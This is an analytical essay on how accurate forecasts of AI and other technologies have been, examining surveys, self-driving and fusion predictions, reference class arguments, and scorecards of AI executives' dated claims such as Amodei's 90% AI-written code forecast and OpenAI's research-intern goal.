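People who expect AI to advance quickly have sometimes underestimated its progress. Epoch AI, a research institute, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so the group was much more optimistic about the pace of progress than most AI researchers.

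| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
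| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was too low on five of the seven questions, though only slightly on two of them. The largest miss was on revenue. The survey had given respondents an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion; the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI calculates that even with the right figure, assuming that revenue would triple each year, the upper end of what many respondents assumed, would have led to a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

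Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings in four areas. OpenAI raised three, including the rating for chemical and biological weapons, which the median respondent had given a 30% chance. Nobody could score the fourth, persuasion, because OpenAI removed the category. Epoch AI links the low forecast for weapons to another study, in which superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help non-experts.

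These results count against the view that AI enthusiasts always predict too much too soon. But the questions all concerned one industry in one year, so a single burst of progress could have affected most of the answers, and the table contains fewer independent cases than it appears to. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so the survey gives no reason to prefer either group's long-range dates.

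Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined an earlier set of forecasts, which Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019 from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Prieto found no overall bias, but only because opposite errors offset each other: the forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Selecting only one kind of question could have made the same group look too pessimistic or too optimistic. Most of the questions closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT, so the tournament is now mainly of historical interest.

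The State of AI Report, an annual review written by investors, has graded 69 of its own predictions for the coming year, made from 2018 to 2025. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48% if partial successes count as misses, 57% if they get half credit and 67% if they count as hits. The authors publish their reasons for each verdict and don't edit old predictions, but they grade themselves. They advise readers to treat partial verdicts with suspicion, and five of the ten verdicts in the latest round were partial.

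One of those five was a prediction that opposition to data centres would sway some of the 2026 US elections. The authors graded it partial before the November vote, because the opposition had grown but its effect on the results was unknown. The prediction was still pending, so leaving it out would have been more accurate than giving it half credit.

A separate page, *The Calls We Got Right*, describes 11 of the best predictions, including the data-centre one. It also gives the full tally of hits and misses, but a list copied from the 11 examples alone would look impressive and omit the 23 misses.

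The authors attribute their misses more to timing than to direction. In 2023, for example, they predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year, and it happened later than that. Timing errors are a minor fault for a reader who wants to know whether a technology is coming, but they are the main fault for one deciding how much weight to give a predicted date.

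### Optimism and the shortage of insiders

Across these sets, optimism varied with what people were forecasting. Kahn and Wiener were far too confident that a long list of inventions would arrive, and most Kickstarter founders were too confident about their own schedules. Forecasters who could extrapolate from a benchmark score were more accurate and sometimes too cautious. An executive's date for AGI is more like Kahn and Wiener's forecasts than a benchmark forecast, because there is no agreed measure of AGI.

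None of the studies scored the chief executives or chief scientists of technology companies as a group. Among the organisations in Mullins' study, NASA comes closest to an insider because it builds much of what it forecasts. In one of its two reports, 19 of 28 forecasts succeeded (68%), and in the other, 15 of 37 did (41%). Both rates exceed the whole set's 35%, so builders aren't always worse than outsiders. But the more successful report extrapolated quantitative trends, which was the best of the common methods in the study. The checkers also had to interpret 79% of that report's forecasts to a moderate degree before scoring them.

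Researchers looking for a complete set of forecasts tend to use reports that contain dozens of dated ones, while executives usually mention dates one at a time in interviews, talks and posts. Tournaments and surveys depend on volunteers, and a chief executive who enters one risks an embarrassing score for little gain. Mollick could study founders because Kickstarter displayed their delivery dates before anyone knew the outcome. AI executives have no equivalent place to register dates, so anyone compiling a complete set of their predictions can draw only on what they chose to say in public.

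## How analogies such as self-driving cars and fusion are chosen

Without a complete record of the dates insiders predicted, people usually argue from one or two familiar technologies. Sceptics of early AGI dates cite self-driving cars and fusion power, which arrived years later than predicted or have yet to arrive. Their opponents cite eminent scientists who dismissed flight and atomic energy not long before engineers achieved them. The choice of examples largely determines the conclusion, and several of the examples look different once someone checks who said what and when.

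### The self-driving record

Much of the case against self-driving predictions rests on those made by Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla. Between September 2013 and January 2026, he made at least 37 dated claims about self-driving Teslas. Of these, 28 missed, two came true, four came partly true and three are pending until the end of 2026.

Nearly all of Musk's missed predictions concern one achievement, a car that drives itself without supervision, so they amount to little more than one independent case. They are still strong evidence about the reliability of his dates. In late 2015 he expected full autonomy in two or three years, and from 2018 to 2025 he usually expected it by the end of the current year or the next. Tesla's electric lorry provides a separate test. When he unveiled it in November 2017, he predicted production in 2019, but production began in October 2022, more than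 twice as long a wait as he had promised. His two clear successes were predictions of events less than four months ahead: a car driving itself from the factory to a customer's home, and the start of production of the Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel.

A delay ratio, the actual time to arrival divided by the predicted time, puts such claims on a common scale. In April 2019, Musk predicted over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020. Tesla first ran some without a safety monitor in the car in January 2026, which gives a ratio of about 4 for the first robotaxis if he meant the end of 2020. The ratio for a million robotaxis can't be calculated yet, since Tesla's fleet in Texas had about 420 in early September 2026.

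Other companies' promises turned out differently. In September 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would experience self-driving cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, after 1.6 times the five years Brin had allowed. Ford said in August 2016 that it would have driverless cars in commercial service by 2021, but Argo AI, which it backed to develop the technology, closed in 2022. General Motors planned a robotaxi service for 2019. Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024.

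A list of the companies that still offer rides would omit Ford and Cruise and make the industry's promises look more reliable than they were. These two failures are still easy to find because they involved famous carmakers. Few people now quote the plans of Starsky Robotics, a driverless lorry start-up that closed in 2020.

Adding the closed companies doesn't always make the record worse. Ford never delivered its car, so its prediction about its own product failed. But the broader prediction that some company would be running driverless taxis by 2021 came true, because Waymo was already doing so in Phoenix. Most lists of broken self-driving promises count only companies' predictions about their own products. An AI executive's date for their own next product is comparable to those, but a date for AGI built by anyone is closer to the broader prediction.

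### Fusion's moving date

According to an old joke, fusion power is always 30 years away. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tested this in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* by collecting 45 publications from 1986 to 2022 that stated how far away fusion power was. They fitted one curve to the predicted waits for a demonstration plant that supplies the grid, and another to those for a commercial plant. The table shows the demonstration curve at ten-year intervals, with the date each wait implies.

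| Year of statement | Fitted wait | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 |

The predicted wait for fusion rose and then fell, rather than staying constant as in the joke. But the expected date slipped by 29 years in two decades before it stabilised. For the date to stay the same, the wait has to shrink by ten years every decade. In straight-line fits to the whole period, the wait shrinks by only 2.5 years per decade for a demonstration plant and 4.3 for a commercial one, and neither trend is statistically significant. The curves fit better, but the end of a curve depends heavily on the last few points, many of which reflect the plans of new companies and national programmes.

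The sample is also a poor record of what insiders predicted. Its sources include fusion scientists, government roadmaps, magazines and a student journal, and Takeda and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't make the search systematic. About a dozen of the 45 publications only repeat the joke, but they count each as a forecast because they assume that people who quote the joke share its sentiment. One of these, a 2011 book meant to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away, is in the data as a prediction of 50 years.

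Some genuine forecasts also changed meaning when the review recorded them. A 1989 committee wrote that large-scale commercial use would come "at the earliest" in 2015 and beyond, and probably in 2030 and beyond. The review recorded this as 25 to 40 years and used the midpoint, which falls around 2021. A scorer using that date would count a miss, although the committee's statement, which mostly ruled out early commercial use, is still consistent with events.

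The committee's chairman, the physicist John Holdren, has followed fusion since the 1960s and complains of a long cycle of over-optimism and disappointment. In the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated 2026), he writes that he would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050. A sample of fusion predictions that includes only the promises will miss insiders like him.

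The review includes nothing from before 1986, so it misses the decades in which the joke probably began. The evidence from those years is mainly recollections. Peter Turchi, who has worked around plasma physics for 60 years, recalls in *Fusion power's future* (2022) that reactors were said to be 10 years away when the programmes were 10 years old, 20 years away when they were 20, and so on. The review's curve of predicted waits for commercial plants fits this pattern for a while, peaking at 53 years in 2001, when research was about 50 years old. By 2022, Turchi's rule would have given a wait of about 70 years, but companies were aiming for dates 8 to 28 years ahead.

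Those companies may create the next survivorship problem. In Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?*, published in May 2026, the founder of a fusion start-up says that over 50 private companies are pursuing fusion, most of them less than ten years old, and that many will disappear or merge within a decade. He also argues that past optimism assumed steady funding that never came. This is partly an excuse, but a forecast of "ten years away if governments pay for it" should be scored with its condition, which the joke that fusion is always ten years away omits.

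Even a perfect collection of fusion forecasts would cover only one technology. It could show how experts' predicted dates change while a hard problem remains unsolved, but not how often hard problems stay unsolved.

### Scientists who said it could not be done

The astronomer Simon Newcomb is the usual example of a scientist who wrongly dismissed flight. A quotation in which he calls heavier-than-air flight "utterly impossible" often circulates with the date 1902 and no source. His article in The Independent of 22 October 1903 is easier to date and more qualified. He thought people might well discover natural forces in the twentieth century that would carry them between continents, but he doubted that anyone could build a successful flying machine from the materials and engines then known. The Wright brothers flew eight weeks later with the kind of materials and engine he had doubted.

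Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting on 11 September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He was talking about experiments that bombarded atoms with particles and used far more energy than they released. In the popular version, he instead declared nuclear chain reactions impossible, less than a day before Leo Szilard discovered how to produce one. Szilard read about the speech and soon thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons, but he didn't know which element would sustain it. Chemists discovered the fission of uranium in 1938, and the first reactor ran in 1942.

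Both men were badly wrong about what was coming, despite their qualifications. But neither gave a date, so their delay ratios can't be calculated. Newcomb was also an outsider to aviation. Wilbur Wright is a better match for an AI executive because he was building the machine. In 1908 he recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later, a delay ratio of 0.04. An inventor who made the same prediction and then gave up would have been closer to the truth about his own machine, but would have had no audience for the recollection.

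### Selecting on the outcome

Choosing cases because of how they ended is called selecting on the outcome, or on the dependent variable. The political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990) explained the danger in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Scholars had noticed that several fast-growing economies, such as South Korea and Taiwan, kept their trade unions weak, and inferred that repressing labour helped countries grow. Geddes examined a much wider range of developing countries and found little sign of the relationship. Many slow-growing countries had also repressed labour, but scholars studying economic miracles had no reason to look at them.

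Suppose insiders predicted that each of 100 technologies would arrive within ten years, and 40 did. They predicted that none of another 100 would arrive in that time, but five did. A sceptic can cite the 60 failed predictions from the first group, and an opponent can cite the five surprises from the second. Both will miss that a technology was eight times as likely to arrive within ten years if insiders expected it to. Their predictions of arrival were therefore useful evidence, even though most were wrong.

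In a 2024 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander considers a similar argument about the dangers of AI, which he calls the "coffeepocalypse": people once worried about coffee and it turned out to be fine, so AI will be fine too. Alexander gives the obvious reply that people have also worried about things that did happen. He then admits that his own side uses the Rutherford story in much the same way, and tries to work out whether either argument has any merit.

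A single example may be meant to prove that experts can be wrong, but that refutes only people who claim absolute certainty, and few do. It may instead be meant to remind listeners of many similar cases. The arguer then has to show that false alarms are more common than ignored warnings, and there are long lists of both. Alexander thinks that insisting on such proof would rule out more than 90% of public argument.

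His most useful suggestion is that an example's weight depends on how the arguer found it. Suppose a reader is unsure whether 10% or 60% of insiders' dated claims fail. If someone draws one claim at random and it has failed, the odds shift by six to one towards the higher rate. If someone searches ten claims for a failure, they will find one 65% of the time at the lower rate and almost always at the higher one, so finding one shifts the odds by only about 1.5 to one. With a hundred claims to search, they will almost certainly find a failure at either rate, so the odds barely shift. Many people searched for a long time to find the examples of self-driving cars and fusion.

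Alexander adds that the coffee story is inaccurate. Rulers feared that coffee houses would foster revolution, and organising there did contribute to revolutions.

### Reference class tennis

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, uses the phrase "reference class tennis" for disputes in which two people each insist on their own class of past cases. He used it in a 2012 exchange with Holden Karnofsky, a charity evaluator who expected advanced AI to resemble software such as Google Maps, which gives advice but doesn't act on it. Yudkowsky objected that advanced AI would differ from Google Maps far more than Google Maps differs from other advice-giving software. Many programs give no advice, so he suspected that people could pick the class after deciding on the conclusion.

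He later turned this into a rule. If the new case is less like the examples than the examples are like each other, the reasoning is analogy and shouldn't be given the credibility of reference class forecasting. In his view, the experiments that support statistical comparison involve predicting a new case from past cases of the same kind, such as how late someone will buy Christmas presents from how late they were in previous years. He considers this different from picking five events that ended alike and declaring a sixth to be of the same type. By this rule, an argument from self-driving cars and fusion to AGI is an analogy, since nobody has shown that AGI belongs in the same class.

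Kokotajlo proposed in *Taboo “Outside View”* that people stop using the term, which he had found applied to trend extrapolation, deference to experts, gut feelings that something sounds like science fiction, and much else. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. One of his examples is a correction for selection bias. People notice that those who expect AI soon are more likely to join the field, so they move their own predicted dates later and call this the outside view. But they choose the size of the correction by intuition and ignore biases that run the other way. Kokotajlo doesn't object to reference classes, or even to analogies, as long as people say which one they are using.

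The replies defend statistical comparison on several grounds. One commenter points out that even the Christmas example requires judgement, because someone must decide whether to count the last ten years or a whole adult life. On this view, reference classes and analogies differ in degree. A critic of Yudkowsky's definition objects that it makes anyone who plays reference class tennis wrong by definition, and that refusing all comparisons in favour of detailed argument is another way to win the game. A later reviewer of Kokotajlo's essay argues that people misuse many good concepts, and that asking "what do you mean?" would be enough. Kokotajlo called this milder proposal sensible but stood by his own.

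Another defender offered a case in which a loose class would have helped. Some people had argued that AI reached the intelligence of an insect just as computers reached the power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should follow once computers matched the human brain. But the roboticist Hans Moravec had described the machines of his day as insect-like decades earlier, and in 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom placed insect-level AI in the 1970s. The defender saw these earlier impressions as a reason to distrust the new one. Another participant suggested that Bostrom's remark may have been a joking way of saying "pretty dumb", and that more recent comparisons looked at what insects can do. The defender agreed that careful measurement would weaken the old cases as evidence.

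That exchange was more useful than most disputes over reference classes because each side said what would make the comparison stronger or weaker. Yudkowsky's rule is a good test of how much confidence a comparison deserves, but even a weak comparison can be a reason to check an argument more carefully.

### One claim in four classes

Suppose an executive says at the start of 2026 that a new AI capability will exist in five years. A reader who wants to correct this date from past cases can multiply the five years by the typical delay ratio of a reference class:

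corrected date = date of claim + delay ratio × predicted wait

The classes and ratios below are invented.

| Reference class | Typical delay ratio | Corrected date |
|---|---|---|
| Software already in testing | 1 | 2031 |
| New hardware products | 1.5 | Mid-2033 |
| Systems that must work safely in public | 3 | 2041 |
| Technologies that never arrived | None | No date |

The executive's words and the evidence about the technology are the same in every row, but the answer ranges from five years to never. The technologies in the last class were also chosen by their outcome. A fair version of that class would contain every technology that looked similar when its builders made their promises, including those that later arrived. Many entries under "never" would be technologies that could still arrive. If fusion was said to be ten years away in the early 1960s, as Turchi remembers, its ratio is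 at least 6 and still growing.

One remedy is to use several reference classes and weight them. Muehlhauser recommended this in an essay on model combination, and suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" as a reminder that there are others. He compared combining them to choosing a restaurant based on online reviews, a friend's opinion and one's usual taste in food. The forecaster can then adjust for special knowledge of the case.

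It makes no sense to average "2031" with "never", so a forecaster has to combine probabilities instead. Suppose the fair version of each class gives these chances that the capability will exist by a certain year, with the last class replaced by long-shot technologies that seldom arrive:

| Reference class | By 2031 | By 2036 | By 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software already in testing | 50% | 85% | 95% |
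| New hardware products | 25% | 65% | 85% |
| Systems that must work safely in public | 5% | 30% | 50% |
| Long-shot technologies | 0% | 4% | 6% |
| Equal weights | 20% | 46% | 59% |
| Optimist's weights (40, 30, 20, 10) | 29% | 60% | 74% |
| Sceptic's weights (10, 20, 40, 30) | 12% | 35% | 48% |

Two readers who each choose a single class could disagree by 50 percentage points about 2031. If they use all four classes but weight them quite differently, they disagree by 17. They also know that their disagreement is about how closely the capability resembles each class. But the method doesn't supply the weights, and a person who can add classes freely can still steer the result. A participant in the discussion of Muehlhauser's essay suggested fixing the list of classes before stating the problem, which would remove some of that freedom.

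Adjusting a forecast for special knowledge can help or hurt. Muehlhauser's example is the speed of single computer processors, which rose steadily for decades until around 2004. Extending the trend would have missed the change, but engineers knew that leaking current would become a serious obstacle. A researcher who checked the industry's technical roadmaps for Muehlhauser found that they had warned of the obstacle well in advance and timed it quite accurately. Yet the speeds they projected, which they described as targets rather than predictions, stayed far too high until the 2007 edition.

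The other remedy is to use several reference classes to set an explicit starting probability. Kokotajlo cites Tom Davidson's 2021 report on AI timelines for Open Philanthropy as a proper use of reference classes. According to Issawiki's *Reference class forecasting on human achievements argument for AI timelines*, the report draws on classes such as ambitious technologies in science and engineering and notable mathematical conjectures. Davidson then adjusts the result for the number of researchers and the spending on computation.

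A simple rule of this type starts with p, the chance of success in the first year of serious effort, and lowers it with each of n years of failure:

chance in the next year = 1 / (1/p + n)

If AI research began in 1956, n is about 70. Suppose one class gives a p of 1 in 50 and another gives 1 in 300. The chance of success in the next five years is then 4.0% using the first class and 1.3% using the second. These estimates differ by a factor of three, down from the initial factor of six, because both take into account the same 70 years of failure.

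In this example, counting effort instead of years changes the result much more than the choice of class does. If the next five years bring as much research effort as the previous 70, they count as 70 further attempts, and the chances rise to 37% and 16%. Critics can see and dispute the choice between years and effort, which is harder when someone simply says that AGI is like fusion. Neither calculation uses evidence about what current AI systems can do, so a forecaster has to add that separately.

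## Counting AI executives' dates: how the rules change the result

Some of the deadlines AI executives set have passed, so anyone can check part of their record directly instead of arguing by analogy with fusion or self-driving cars. Several websites track these predictions. Most are amateur or machine-written and have little authority, but they show how much a compiler's rules affect the result.

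### Lists of misses

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* is a list that software compiled from web pages in August 2026. It has four versions with different rules.

| Entries | People | Rule | Entries for Elon Musk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 30 | Every separate statement | 6 (14%) |
| 29 | 29 | One statement per person | At most 1 (3%) |
| 23 | 23 | One statement per person | At most 1 (4%) |
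| 6 | 4 | Every separate statement | 3 (50%) |

Half of the shortest version is about one man, who nearly disappears from the versions with one entry per person.

All 29 forecasters in Keenable's 29-entry version missed their deadlines. The headline figure of 12 of 29 (41%) is not the failure rate, because it counts only the forecasters who set their deadlines in the last ten years. The other 17 made their predictions before 2016.

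The longest version also shows how a list can leave out a correct prediction. The chess master David Levy bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. Keenable includes him only because he lost a later extension of the bet. It counts two of the 44 predictions as too pessimistic, one by the roboticist Rodney Brooks and one by Hubert Dreyfus. That number should be three, because Levy also lost by underestimating computers.

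AGIRecord, an amateur archive of 37 forecasts, includes both open and failed forecasts. It has no category for forecasts that came true, so its hit rate can only be zero.

### Trackers that also count hits

The AI Prophecy Index tracks 56 predictions by the researchers Carl Shulman, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ajeya Cotra. None of them runs an AI company, though Aschenbrenner used to work at OpenAI. The site calculates its hit rate from resolved predictions only, which favours early hits. It has already confirmed a forecast that annual AI investment would reach $1 trillion by about 2027, while Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by about 2027 is still open, so it can't yet count against him. The site also confirmed a forecast of $100 billion in annual AI revenue by counting all the cloud revenue of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, much of which is unrelated to AI.

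Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) gives the industry "0 clean wins" from five predictions. One was that OpenAI would release GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. OpenAI released it that August, but the site marked the prediction "Shipped (badly)", grading the product instead of the date. Another prediction, that 2025 would be the year of the AI agent, has no named author. Counting only dated claims by named people, with GPT-5 as a hit and the site's other verdicts unchanged, gives one hit, two misses and one pending claim.

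The State of AI Report also separates pending claims from resolved ones, but this affects its result less. Its nine open predictions all cover the same twelve months, and the following year's report publishes the verdicts together, so early hits are counted little sooner than late misses.

A compiler can avoid some hindsight bias by recording predictions before anyone knows the outcome. *2025 in AI predictions* does this for named people, including one who thought AGI more likely than not in 2026 and one who suggested that the AI bubble might burst that year. Sceptics' predictions need checking too, and Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* examines those of one of the industry's best-known critics.

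Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* leaves out statements such as "AI will transform everything", as any scorer must, because they are too vague to score. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI's promoters benefit from this vagueness, because nobody can check a promise about an undefined future. An executive who names a date is therefore easier to fault than one who makes a bigger promise without a date.

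### Amodei on AI-written code

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of "the code" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He said "I think we'll be there in three to six months", so the latest deadline was September 2025. He didn't specify whose code he meant.

If Amodei meant all software, he was wrong. Fortune (2026) cites a January 2026 study that found AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions American programmers put on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Microsoft's chief executive gave a figure of 30% for his company in April 2025. That was only a month after Amodei spoke, so it is poor evidence about September, although the share is very unlikely to have tripled to 90% in five months.

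The prediction looks better if it covered only Anthropic. About seven months after making it, Amodei told Salesforce's head, Marc Benioff, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of the company's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams but not uniformly. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes even this. Drawing partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, Redwood estimated that only a minority of teams had reached 90%, and that AI wrote about half of the lines merged into the company's shared codebase.

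Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026.

| Code counted | Date of figure | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Python functions on GitHub, US | Published January 2026 | About 29% |
| Lines merged at Anthropic (Redwood Research's estimate) | About October 2025 | About 50% |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once (Redwood Research's estimate) | About October 2025 | Probably closer to 90% than 50% |
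| Anthropic as a whole (spokesperson) | January 2026 | 70–90% |
| Lines merged at Anthropic (company's figure) | May 2026 | Over 80% |

By the usual measure, merged lines, the prediction therefore missed its deadline even for Anthropic. It may still have been unfulfilled 14 months after Amodei made it, which would mean a delay ratio above 2.3, taking the end of his range as the deadline. The delay is hard to measure more precisely. Anthropic considers its figure conservative, because its records miss some of Claude's code and other software automatically generated some of the remaining lines. Its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code. All the figures for Anthropic also depend on the company or its employees, who have an interest in the answer.

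Amodei later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That would be a small error in a ten-year forecast, but it is two to four times the longest wait he gave for AI-written code. Fye and colleagues allowed an error of 30% of the predicted wait, which would have given him less than two extra months. His later *Policy on the AI Exponential* claims only that models write "most of the code at major AI companies". That is easier to defend, but a scorer should grade the original statement.

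He also said at the same event that in twelve months AI "may be" writing essentially all code. Keenable's longest version counts this as a second miss, although saying that something may happen is not predicting that it will. He said he was 70% to 80% confident that models would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields in two, three or maybe four years. This claim matters most for judging his AGI dates, but it can't be counted as a missed deadline until March 2029.

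### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI set a target of having an intern-level research assistant by September 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as calling this "plausible". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quotes him as adding, "We may totally fail at this goal". But a reporter for The Information described the same target as a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist.

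A scorer could reasonably exclude it because it was a goal. But Keenable's software counted Benioff's goal of a billion AI agents by the end of 2025 as a miss, and anyone who counts failed goals also has to count successful ones.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI doesn't seem to have weakened this definition at the last moment, because The Decoder had already quoted Pachocki describing a system for tasks "that would take a person a few days".

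The evidence is weaker than the announcement suggests. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether its agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks. Over half of the successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This is compatible with the definition, since interns need help too. But four to eight hours is at most one working day, so the figures are little evidence of how well the system handles tasks that take several days.

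The goal is therefore a hit by the company's own account, and outsiders haven't confirmed it. A scorer who accepts OpenAI's word would also have had to accept Amodei's "absolutely true". It would be more accurate to mark such claims as self-reported and calculate the hit rate with and without them.

### Legg's probabilities

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave probabilities instead of a single date. In a 2011 interview he put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming that no war or other disaster interrupted progress.

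AGIRecord's *Shane Legg* lists his "predicted arrival" as 2018 and marks it incorrect, using a quotation that doesn't appear in the interview it cites. Keenable's longest version also counts 2018 as a miss. But Legg had given human-level AI a 10% chance of existing by then. Musk estimated a 10% chance that his company's next model would achieve AGI, and Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* similarly lists this as a claim to check against reality.

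The Brier score is a better way to grade a probability. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

| Deadline | Legg's probability | Score if human-level AI exists by then | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 2028 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2050 | 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

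Legg's forecast for 2018 scored 0.01, nearly perfect. His forecast for 2028 will score 0.25 whatever happens, so the outcome can't show whether 50% was a good estimate. With 20 such forecasts about unrelated events, we could check whether about ten came true, but Legg has made only one. Leaving probabilistic forecasts out of a scorecard would avoid these problems, but it would exclude some of the most careful forecasters.

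Legg still gives the same date, but perhaps for a different milestone. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he now means a system that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. His date hasn't moved if he had minimal AGI in mind in 2011, but if he meant full AGI, it has slipped from 2028 to between 2031 and 2034. In that interview he called "human level" a rather vague term, so it may be impossible to tell which he meant.

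Legg also made a prediction that is easier to check. At the end of 2011, he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. DeepMind's Gato, released in 2022, could caption images, chat and control a robot arm, but it didn't process sound. If Gato counts as a proto-AGI, the delay ratio is about 1.3. AGIRecord's entry for Legg doesn't include this prediction.

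### Cautious insiders

Frontier Voices, an amateur archive of statements by nine AI leaders, has only 11 records for Legg, the fewest of the nine. Someone who compiles predictions from whatever is easiest to find will therefore tend to miss him, and other quiet insiders will not be in the archive at all.

The choice of insiders also changes the range of dates. Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year, and Amodei's range for Nobel-level models ends in 2029. Counting only these two gives dates from 2025 to 2029. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years away. Yann LeCun, while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, expected human-level AI to take at least a decade. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has put AGI about a decade away. Including these three extends the range to 2035 or later.

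The five were not all describing the same milestone, so part of the spread in their dates comes from differing definitions. But any rule about who counts as an insider will also skew the result toward one end of the range. Counting only current chief executives keeps Musk and drops LeCun and Karpathy, while counting only people who have led AI research does nearly the reverse.

Executives can also become more cautious. In July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that AI agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. This can count as a miss on a scorecard only if he had given a date beforehand, but he still publicly admitted that he had been too optimistic.

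### Have "the AI people" been right?

Matthews bases his case for trusting people who expected fast AI progress partly on a 2015 conference of effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. He recalls talking to Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic; Amanda Askell, who shaped Claude's personality; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded Redwood Research. Matthews admits he doesn't remember everyone he met. He is more likely to remember people who became prominent, and may have forgotten others who were just as convinced but spent the next decade on ideas that failed.

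Careers are also a poor substitute for forecasts. Askell and Shlegeris were not yet working full-time on AI safety in 2015, and Matthews mainly credits the group with being open to the idea that AI could transform society, an idea with no deadline. Olah and Askell then helped build the technology, so their success reflects their work as well as their foresight. A fair tally of the speakers would also have to include Musk, who was on the conference's main panel and has more entries than anyone else in Keenable's longest list of misses.

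Matthews' recent evidence is stronger because it consists of actual forecasts. He reports that at the end of 2024, Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford made very accurate predictions about AI in 2025, and that their main error was underestimating revenue. In 2024, Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and the total is on track for $650–700 billion. But Matthews chose these three from a large community after seeing how well they had done.

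He could make a better argument without relying on any individual. He singled out this community in a 2015 Vox article that criticised it, so he can't have chosen it because it turned out to be right. Its members thought AI would probably improve quickly and could matter enormously, while most computer scientists did not foresee how far deep learning would go. When two groups disagree in advance and one turns out to be closer to the truth, that group deserves more trust in the next dispute, even if it got many details wrong. It needs only a better record than the people who dismissed the subject, not a high hit rate.

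It is still one disagreement about one technology, and it was more about direction than dates. The community Matthews trusts also disagrees about what comes next. When Redwood Research disputed Amodei's claim, Anthropic expected powerful AI by early 2027, while the Redwood researcher who wrote the analysis gave about even odds that AI would fully automate research engineering at the leading company by the start of 2032. Trusting the community gives no reason to prefer one of these dates, and Matthews doesn't claim that it does. He is still extremely sceptical of forecasts of 30% annual economic growth, but in 2015 he would have dismissed them outright.

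## How to build a fair reference class for AI executives' dates

The people who track AI executives' predictions started from statements that somebody had already noticed. It would be fairer to start from a list of people, chosen without regard to what they predicted, and then look for their statements. Mollick got such a list of founders from Kickstarter, but researchers studying executives would have to build their own.

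| Step | Bias it reduces |
|---|---|
| List who held which roles on fixed past dates | Failed companies and forgotten people drop out |
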